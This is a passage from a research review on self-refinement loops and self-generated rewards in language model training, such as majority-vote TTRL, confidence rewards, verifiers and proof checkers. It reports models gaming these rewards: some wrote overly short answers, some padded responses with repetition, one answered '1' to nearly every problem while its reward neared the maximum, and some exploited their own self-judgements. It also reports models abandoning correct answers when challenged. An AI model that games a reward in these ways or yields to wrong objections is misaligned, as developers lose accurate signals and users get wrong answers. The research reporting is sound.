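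The task is also easier than SCoRe's. The model is asked for another answer only when someone already knows that its answer is wrong, so it cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. The penalty applies only to repeated answers, so a model that changes its answer to the prime sum from 86 to 78 avoids it even if it uses the same method. The models in these training experiments had at most 7 billion parameters.

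### Refining in the middle of an answer

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to revise their answers while writing them. The model marks a passage of its reasoning as a refinement, then continues from the refined version. To judge whether refining was worthwhile, they compared the final answer with several answers written without refinement. A clearly better answer earned 1 point, a clearly worse one lost 1, and one of similar quality lost half a point.

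Without the comparison, every refinement earned a reward whether it helped or not, so the model made needless ones. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 56.2 over ten tests, close to its starting score of 55.9, compared with 61.7 under the full method. The full method also raised Qwen3-8B's average from 60.9 to 69.1. More than four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's gain under the full method came from two of the ten tests, MMLU and a summarisation task, and its score on the GSM8K word problems didn't change.

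Han and colleagues also report that, in a sample of 384 questions, the trained model correctly answered 235 of the 267 that the starting model got wrong. That would be a rise of about 61 percentage points, far more than on any of the ten tests, so the sample is very unlikely to be typical. The comparison is also between two models rather than between one model's answers before and after refinement. The paper's main results cover accuracy and length but not diversity or repeated errors.

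As a baseline, Han and colleagues trained the same two models with their own version of SCoRe. It raised Qwen3-8B's average to 64.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's to 48.2. They used different training data from the original, but the result suggests SCoRe doesn't transfer easily to every model.

### Recovering from a failed attempt

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) returned to supervised fine-tuning but changed what the model imitates. They cut each of the model's failed attempts off halfway and had the model continue from there five times. They trained only on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the failed half as context, so the model never learns to write the mistake itself. In the training that Cheng and colleagues used against contextual drag, the solutions instead started from scratch.

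On the 2025 AIME, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 30.0% to 37.5% after training on recovery examples, and to 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. On most other tests, the two methods scored within two points of each other. Some of the recovery examples may not show a recovery, since the first half of a failed attempt can be free of errors.

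Chen and colleagues argue that their method keeps improving with more data, whereas training on correct solutions stops helping. When they increased the number of correct solutions from 8,000 to 10,000, the AIME 2025 score fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. But the score also fell with their method, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when they used only the first round of recovery data. It reached 43.3% at 10,000 examples only when they added a second round, made from attempts that had failed to recover the first time. At 8,000 examples, adding the second round slightly lowered the score. The test has 30 problems, so these changes are hard to interpret, but they show no sign that a second round did lasting damage.

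The trained model also wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on one test, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions. This shows a change in style, but the model may not have corrected more errors. The results include only pass@1, so they can't show whether the model lost variety or repeated fewer of its old errors.

### Whether reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models go back over their work without being asked, so ordinary RLVR might already teach them to revise. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* with eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark each place an answer appeared in a response, then checked whether the next answer differed. Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before, or with one that was equally right. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer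 into a right one.

These shares understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reflection, which made up 30% of the text, had been removing about a fifth of the errors. The method also doesn't count mistakes that a model fixes before it first states an answer.

Training, however, seems to improve the first answer far more than the reflection. In one seven-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. For a larger model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. At every share, a wrong answer was followed by a right one about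 4% to 6% of the time.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a solution, in over a million responses from small models at different points in GRPO training. Such changes appeared in about 6% of responses and did not become more common with training. Responses that contained one were usually less accurate, though models may simply change course more often on hard problems. Reconsidering did help when the researchers chose the moment. An instruction to reconsider, given when the model's token entropy was high, raised accuracy on MATH problems by 8.4 points.

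Training a model to reflect on its answers can produce a small net gain. In *REIN* (2026), which also teaches a model to abstain when unsure, reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and corrupted 22 of 2,454 right ones. The correction rate was 12 times the corruption rate, well above the ratio of 3.3 needed to break even at that accuracy, but the net gain was only 60 answers in about 3,200.

### Designing against the collapse

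A model that revises its answers also needs to keep the correct ones when challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models argue against the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 25%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84% and 93%. Both models often gave in, whether or not the objection was correct. SCoRe training improved their first answers but hardly changed how often they gave up right ones.

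The researchers then trained each model against its own objections. The model had to judge each objection before giving a final answer, and it was penalized equally for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a correct objection. They argue that with only the first penalty, the model would become stable by never revising its answers. On average across 11 challengers not used in training, the share of right answers abandoned was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma than with ordinary training.

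Models trained to revise can therefore correct more answers than they spoil, which is evidence against the claim that a loop must entrench its errors. But the gains depended on rewards aimed at particular failures. Without those rewards, training led to copied answers in SCoRe, repeated answers in the "try again" experiments and needless refinements in Han and colleagues' experiments. Later work has kept similar safeguards. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, first trains it on many revisions of one shared attempt, then on both attempts together. This combination worked better than the alternatives. All of these methods used known answers or another outside standard to decide which revisions to reward, so they don't show what a model would learn if it had to judge its own revisions.

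## Fourth premise: when approval comes from the model, its common errors are strengthened

Most of the training methods described so far need someone to supply an answer key or a checker. To avoid this, researchers have tried computing rewards from the model's own outputs. The fourth premise is that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, including its most common mistakes.

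The best-known reward of this kind is the majority-vote reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model attempts a problem many times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 if it does not, and a method such as GRPO then updates the weights. This reward doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the model can even train on the test problems before it is evaluated on them.

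Other rewards measure the model's confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including the probability of the whole response (the product of its token probabilities), the average log-probability per token, low token entropy, and "self-certainty", which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform. All of them rely on the assumption that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. None of them uses a written critique, the kind of feedback discussed under the first premise.

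### What a vote does to a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer in 45% of its attempts at a problem, the right answer in 35%, and various other answers in 20%. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, so the attempts that reach it earn the reward. With a KL penalty of weight b = 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the probability of a rewarded attempt by e^(1/b), which is e² or about 7.39, and then rescales everything to add up to 1:

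new share of the wrong answer = (0.45 × 7.39) ÷ (0.45 × 7.39 + 0.55) = 0.86

The table continues for a second round that starts from the new policy.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Second most common answer | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Other answers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Two rounds raise accuracy from 45% to 98% if the most common answer is right, but lower it from 35% to 1% if the second most common answer is right.

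He et al. prove that an answer's probability approaches 1 as long as it keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. Real training takes only a small step after each vote, so the probability rises more slowly than in the table. As with true rewards, the ideal policy preserves the relative probabilities of the methods that reach the winning answer, and only the gradient steps would narrow the range of methods.

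One run can therefore raise average accuracy while entrenching errors. Suppose a test has 100 such problems, and the right answer gets the most votes on 70 of them and the second most on 30. Average accuracy starts at 42% and reaches 69% after two rounds. It can never exceed 70%, the share of problems on which the vote was right at the start. On the other 30 problems, pass@16 falls from 99.9% to 20%.

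Larger votes would not help with those 30 problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a small sample of attempts from errors caused by the model's preference for a wrong answer. More attempts reduce only the first kind. In the example, the right answer beats the wrong one in about 28% of votes with 16 attempts, 17% with 64 and 3% with 256, so a larger vote rewards the wrong answer more consistently. Problems where the model prefers a wrong answer generally can't be identified without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

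### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues trained models on majority votes. Ding reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) that reasoning improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, accuracy on three sets of competition problems was as high with the majority-vote reward as with a reward based on the true answers, or higher. Later the results diverged, and accuracy under the majority-vote reward declined. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. These changes affected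 when the decline began, but accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. Their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

Confidence rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. A product of token probabilities shrinks with each added token, so short responses tend to score higher. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.005 for 50. The model trained on this reward learned to write overly brief answers. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short responses, but it allows a model to raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose 20 tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and the model adds 80 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The average probability per token (the geometric mean) rises from 0.50 to 0.86, although the reasoning is no better. Models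 trained on the averaged rewards filled their responses with repetition. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong. Of the three answers that changed, two became right and one became wrong. The direction of change depended on whether the highest-reward attempt was usually correct. This is the most direct support for the premise, though it comes from one small model.

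*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a complete collapse in the same model. During majority-vote training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to its maximum of 2 (one point for agreement and one for a readable answer), while accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By then the model answered "1" to nearly every problem. That answer is correct for about 2.4% of the problems, which accounts for the remaining accuracy.

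The reasoning did not collapse in the same way. One problem asked for the sum of the two values of x that make a fraction's denominator zero. The model correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer. Ye and colleagues also measured how far each part of the response had moved from the starting model. The answer tokens had moved sharply, and the reasoning tokens much less. The easiest way for the model to agree with its other attempts is to change a token or two at the end.

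Starting with a stronger model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Under majority-vote training, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on a set of 5,000 MATH problems and then fell to 75.1%. A developer who wanted to stop at the peak could not identify it from the reward alone. Ye and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to choose the best checkpoints of their collapsing baselines, so the scores they report for these "label-free" methods still depend on some labels.

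Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong votes cause performance to drop in three Qwen3 models. They used the true answers to find the wrong votes and left those problems out of the updates, and training stayed stable. With the wrong votes included, the votes became less and less accurate before performance dropped sharply.

### Why wrong votes can still help

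The calculation with the 45% answer assumes that the model trains on each problem alone, and some results contradict this assumption. Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and its majority-vote accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, its single attempts were more accurate on average than its majority votes had been before. If training had only strengthened the answer that initially won the vote on each problem, accuracy could not have passed 66.4%.

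*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why a single wrong vote has little effect, even on its own problem. All problems share the same weights, and GRPO adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems before applying them. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution makes up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. To do damage, wrong votes on many problems have to push the weights in the same direction.

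Suppose each of B problems contributes a push of length 1, and r is the average cosine between two pushes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The length of their sum is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × r))

For unrelated pushes this is √B, but if the pushes share even a small common direction, it eventually grows in proportion to B. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an r of 0.022 for rewards based on true answers, on problems where the majority was right. For the errors that voting introduced, r was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. The table shows the size of the summed errors as a percentage of the true signal, assuming that r is 0.022 for the signal and one vote in five is wrong.

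| | 256 problems | 2,560 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (r = 0) | 17% | 6% |
| Errors as aligned as the signal (r = 0.022) | 25% | 21% |

Unrelated errors keep shrinking relative to the signal as the batch grows. Aligned errors never fall below 20%, however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways and comparing the direction of each resulting update with the correct direction. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine between the two directions was 1, within the margin of error. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, again 20% of the total, the cosine dropped to 0.29. At about 30%, it was about 1 with random flips but −0.13 with the length-based rule, so training with that rule would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers. When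 majority votes determined the rewards, the cosine was 1, within the margin of error, on all five Qwen and Llama models they examined.

In one batch, the researchers also looked at 76 problems that the majority got wrong. The update based on votes still raised the model's expected accuracy on 82% of them, because the other problems outweighed the mistaken reward. The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Of 134 hard MATH problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those had a right one, about three times as many as would change by chance in a fresh sample of attempts. Only 4.4% of the majorities that were right at the start became wrong.

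He and colleagues trained a model on its majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the true answer, yet accuracy rose on two separate competition tests. However, both teams trained Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The gains may therefore be partly due to the choice of model.

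These results refute the claim that every wrong vote makes a model worse, but they do not show that votes are as good as true answers. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on the 500 MATH problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the run that used votes and to 84.5% in the run that used true answers. The gap between the reward and actual accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points in the first run and stayed at 9 to 10 points in the second. The model trained on votes was giving more weight to wrong majorities, as the premise predicts, even as it improved overall. The paper does not analyse longer runs, in which other researchers saw models collapse.

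### A threshold for collapse

In their experiments, He and colleagues trained a model on problem sets of different sizes, using the same number of training steps for each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding proposes an explanation based on a simplified model. Each problem has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them depends on two numbers, one specific to the problem and one shared by all problems. In a language model, the shared number might represent a general preference for short answers or for the number 1. Training on a problem changes both numbers. With more problems, training returns to each one less often, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it, but the shared number still changes at every step. While many problems are undecided, a chance shift in the shared number toward one answer tips some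 of their votes, and those votes move the shared number further in the same direction.

With three attempts per vote, this amplification lasts until the model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time. After that, a shared push fades. If p is the starting probability of the preferred answer on each problem, and s is the strength of the shared number, collapse sets in at roughly

N = 2.6 ÷ (s² × ln(0.096 ÷ F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

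problems. Ding fitted the constant 2.6 to simulations. For p = 0.62 and s = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulations gave 536. In simulated runs that collapsed, agreement reached 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than a coin toss. Confidence made a large difference. When p rose from 54% to 75%, the threshold rose from 189 problems to 8,740. When p started above 79%, no simulated run collapsed, even with ten times as much training.

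That protection did not fully carry over to a real network. Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One of them started out confident enough to be safe according to the theory, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that the links between problems stay fixed, but in a network they can change during training. A network also has other shared directions besides the one in the formula. The results better supported the idea of a shared direction. The network never collapsed when Ding built it so that no change could push all answers the same way, and it collapsed again when Ding restored a shared direction. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

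Wilson and colleagues agree with Ding that errors do serious harm when they push many problems in the same direction. Their results also fit together as earlier and later stages of training. Wilson and colleagues measured the first 20 steps, in which the errors mostly cancelled out. The errors of different steps still shared a slight common direction, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for true answers. Over nine steps, the errors built up a little faster than chance would explain. Ding's model shows how such a small bias could grow until it dominates, but neither paper tracks this in a language model from the early steps to collapse.

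Ding's account and that of Wilson and colleagues imply different choices of training problems. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems and expect trouble when training repeats them. Yet on He and colleagues' smallest set, the model trained on each problem 600 times and stayed stable, while on the set of 512 it trained on each about 38 times and collapsed. Ding's account fits that result better. The comparison is not entirely fair to Wilson and colleagues, because He and colleagues used batches of 32 problems rather than 256, which leaves less room for errors to cancel.

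Small sets of problems are common in test-time training, where a model trains on the test problems. He et al. saw no collapse when they trained on 40 problems from the AMC, a secondary-school mathematics competition. But a stable run can still narrow the range of a model's answers. After Ye et al. trained Llama 3.2 3B on majority votes at test time, its accuracy on AMC problems rose from 17.5% to 21.1% with one attempt, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

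### Safeguards for self-made rewards

The simplest safeguard is to improve the vote. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model turn each attempt's reasoning into a short Python program, run the program, and check whether its output matches the attempt's answer. Attempts that pass this check get extra votes. For example, nine of 20 attempts might give the same wrong answer and seven the right one. If one of the wrong attempts and five of the right ones pass, and each passing attempt counts as five votes, the right answer wins 27 to 13.

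On the 2024 AIME, a small Qwen mathematics model scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% with ordinary TTRL and 20.8% with checked votes. The benefit of checking was tiny on easy MATH problems and grew with difficulty, as expected, since wrong majorities are more common on hard problems. The program catches faulty calculations but may miss a misreading of the problem, which could pass from the reasoning into the code.

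A model can sometimes check its own work. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that equals a given number. The judgements became less accurate at around step 200, as the models began to exploit them, but then recovered, and true performance kept improving. Countdown is an exception to the premise because its answers are easy to check, and self-correction works best on such tasks.

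Ye and colleagues still reward agreement, but they block updates to the tokens of the final answer, so the model cannot increase its reward just by writing "1" more often. It has to change the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the votes, and add votes by showing the model pairs of its attempts and asking for a short answer.

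Across nine tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 24.0% before training, 32.6% with majority voting, 35.2% with the full method and 35.6% with true answers. Training stayed stable for ten passes through the problems with the mask, but collapsed again without it. Reducing the updates to answer tokens to a quarter of their normal strength also kept training stable, but at three-quarters the model collapsed quickly. In the Llama test-time experiment, pass@8 on the AMC problems fell from 49.4% before training to 41.0% with the mask and 31.3% without it. The mask removes a shortcut, but if most attempts reason their way to the same wrong answer, the reward still reinforces that reasoning.

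A developer can also pay for true answers to a few problems. Wang and colleagues, who had traced the collapse to wrong votes, asked which problems are worth the money. For each problem, they measured the distance between the advantages GRPO would compute from the vote and those it would compute from the true answer. In the example with 20 attempts, a right attempt has an advantage of −0.90 under the vote and +1.36 under the true answer, and the total distance is 8.2. If none of the 20 attempts were right, the distance would be only 4.5, because the true answer would give every attempt an advantage of zero. True answers are therefore most valuable for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

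Choosing which problems to label by this distance improved the models more than choosing them at random or by how the answers were distributed, and training still collapsed under those other strategies. But computing the distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate it in advance. They keep the votes that the first classifier predicts are right. The second classifier ranks the doubtful problems, and they get labels for those at the top of the list and drop the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat TTRL in mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

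## Fifth premise: nothing inside the loop restores what was lost

According to the fifth premise, later rounds can't undo earlier losses, so the damage grows with repetition. This is most plausible for a closed loop, in which everything added after the start comes from the model itself. An open loop also admits outside information, such as the verdicts of an answer key. (In their survey, Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for one that runs without human review, even if a proof checker supplies the verdicts.)

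Open and closed loops have opposite effects on a rare success. Suppose training has cut a model's use of geometry from 10% of attempts to 0.1%, and the model now meets a problem that only geometry solves. About one in 63 groups of 16 attempts will contain a geometric solution. Say the other 15 attempts in that group all reach the same wrong answer. In an open loop with an answer key, GRPO gives the geometric solution an advantage of +3.87, which makes the method more likely. The model can recover geometry this way, though it may take a long time because such groups are rare. In a closed loop with a majority-vote reward, the same solution gets −3.87, so training removes what little use of geometry is left.

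If a loop only passes text from one attempt to the next, restarting without that text restores every method the model had. Within the loop, though, each attempt builds on an earlier one, so the model may keep rewriting the same answer.

### Ten rounds of self-critique

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured how much such rewriting changes an answer. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions for ten rounds. In half of the 144 runs, the model only criticised and rewrote its last answer. In the other half, it also received the result of one outside check in round three, such as a calculation.

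The main measure was the edit distance between successive answers, scaled for their length. In runs without the check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly. In runs with the check, the edit distance was 28% higher just after the check than just before it.

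A loop that has found the right answer should also stop changing, so the decline alone proves little. Wrong answers that persisted as the changes became smaller are stronger evidence. The evidence for the outside check is weaker, because any new text in the prompt might cause a larger rewrite, and a larger rewrite isn't necessarily a better answer. Many runs also never settled. Only nine of GPT-4o-mini's 24 runs without a check reached a point after which the average change stayed below 0.05.

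DeVilling argues that a model without new evidence can rephrase its answer but can't reduce its uncertainty. This claim is too strong for mathematics, where the question already determines the answer and the model may only need the extra computation that further rounds supply.

### Proofs and trained judges

A closed loop can make large gains on proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested one on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. A model writes a proof and reviews it once. The same model, given a second prompt, then checks the proof and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. It revises and rechecks the proof until the proof passes five checks or the system gives up.

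This procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the models instead each wrote 32 solutions and chose the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The models had no web access or other tools, so no outside information entered the loop. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's accuracy, but they report that it seldom missed a critical error. Proofs therefore seem to be another case of the main exception to the first premise, tasks where checking is easier than solving.

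The comparison doesn't hold the amount of computation equal. Gemini almost always used its full allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, and the review gave it another allowance, so some of the gain came from having more tokens to finish. The evaluation group MathArena also tested the method independently with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university-level contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

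Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, opened the loop by training the judge. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning taught a verifier to predict those scores. Since a verifier can predict a low score correctly while inventing the faults, the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed. They then trained a generator to write a proof and assess it, with the reward

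0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

A model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it accurately describes the faults, and 0 if it rates the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, as the first premise predicts.

For the hardest problems, the system keeps a pool of candidate proofs, starting with 64, and writes 64 reviews of each. Each round, it takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight reviews, and writes a revision for each of the 512 pairs. It stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews, or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

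Most of the outside information entered this process early. In the last two rounds of training, a vote among the models' own reviews replaced human scoring entirely, and the results agreed well with the experts in spot checks. At least on contest problems, a loop may need outside judgement only until its own models can judge well.

These results provide little evidence about mode collapse because they measure the quality of proofs, not their variety. A pool of 64 proofs may contain many strategies or 64 versions of one. Such results also don't always depend on refinement. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by generating proofs in parallel, then scoring and consolidating them, without revising them in response to feedback.

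### Eleven days with a proof checker

The longest successful runs have used a formal checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Over 11 days, a team of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

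If a fallible judge were used and one in 5,000 of the proofs it accepted were wrong, the chance that all 29,500 were sound would be about 0.3%. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so these errors can't build up. It can't check whether an intermediate statement is useful or expresses what its author meant, so the agents checked one another's statements.

Lean alone wasn't enough. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform behind the run, reports that earlier attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The platform kept a record of these dependencies outside any one model's context. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents repeating the proof, also using a shared database.

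But the overall strategy came from people. In Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that the proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof he had been formalising. The run is strong evidence that a long loop with a reliable checker need not accumulate errors, but it didn't test whether such a loop keeps a range of strategies.

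### When models don't use accurate feedback

Outside information helps only if it changes the next attempt. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback and up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The models tested included three versions of Llama and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

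Detailed feedback helped much more than a bare verdict. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Every model then levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback, and even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on the AIME problems.

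The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude still failed after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options already shown to be wrong.

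Contextual drag may explain some of this, since each retry included all the earlier answers and feedback. Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes and found no clear link with the model's confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

They also tried to force more variety. Raising the temperature in each round barely helped, because the extra answers were rarely correct. It worked better to sample 25 answers, discard those the model had already tried and pick one of the rest at random, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

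A loop can also remove the faulty reasoning before the model continues. In the loop from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the model writes one step at a time. If the result doesn't match an answer key, the model identifies its first faulty step. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. Across eight models, this corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure applied to continuous text. The loop also used the answer key to determine when to stop, so some corrections may have been lucky retries.

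### Training toward what the checker knows

Outside checks have a different limit when the loop changes the model's weights. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that generates data, discards what a verifier rejects and retrains on the rest. The setting is linear regression, in which the model estimates a set of unknown numbers. The verifier accepts data that fit its own estimates of those numbers, which may be centred on the wrong values.

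They prove that, with enough data per round, the model's estimate converges on the verifier's centre. In a simplified version with a single number, and ignoring noise, each round gives

new estimate = c + ρ × (old estimate − c)

where c is the verifier's centre and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, ρ is 0.5 and the model starts at 7.

| Round | Estimate | Error |
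|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 11 | 1 |

The loop improves quickly, then gets worse as it takes on the verifier's error. With an unbiased verifier, it would converge on the truth.

Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in an image generator that started with only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. They trained verifiers on up to 60,000 real pictures, and the loop kept the 10% of generated digits that the verifier rated most realistic. Over 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator came close to the quality of one trained on all 60,000 pictures. With weaker verifiers it levelled off early or got worse, and without a verifier its quality collapsed. The researchers attribute the eventual plateau partly to a lack of variety, because the verifier was more likely to reject the kinds of digit that were hard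 for the generator to produce.

For reasoning tasks, an answer key provides an unbiased check on which answers are right, but it contains no information about which methods are worth keeping. A model refined in a loop could learn everything in the key and still end up with a single method per problem.

The verifier doesn't have to be very good to help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on generated solutions to an arithmetic task. Without verification, a new model did worse than the model that generated its data, even when trained on 50 times as much data as the generator. With verification, the new model overtook the generator when the verifier reached about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

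*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell when a loop used the same amount of filtered data in every round. When the amount grew each round, performance mostly kept rising, with some decline after very extensive training.

### Several attempts side by side

A loop can also preserve alternatives by keeping several attempts in separate contexts, so that an error in one can't influence the others. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had models write eight solutions to each problem and refine each separately for four rounds. In each round the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. A majority vote among the eight refined solutions decided the answer, with no outside check.

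The table compares this with a vote among eight unrefined solutions, as percentages of problems solved. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | AMC, plain vote | AMC, refined | MATH, plain vote | MATH, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.0 | 67.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.5 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 27.5 | 42.5 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
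| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5 | 32.5 | 49.8 | 56.2 |

The refined solutions take far more computation. Each one requires 13 pieces of generated text (the first attempt and three more in each of four rounds), so the method generates 104 pieces per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions but not the computation. A fair test would give the plain vote about 100 attempts.

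They argue that more attempts would add little because they mostly repeat the same reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, grouping solutions by similarity of meaning gave about 1.2 groups for two attempts and only 2.5 for 32. However, such measures can miss differences in strategy, and a vote can improve with more attempts even if none uses a new method.

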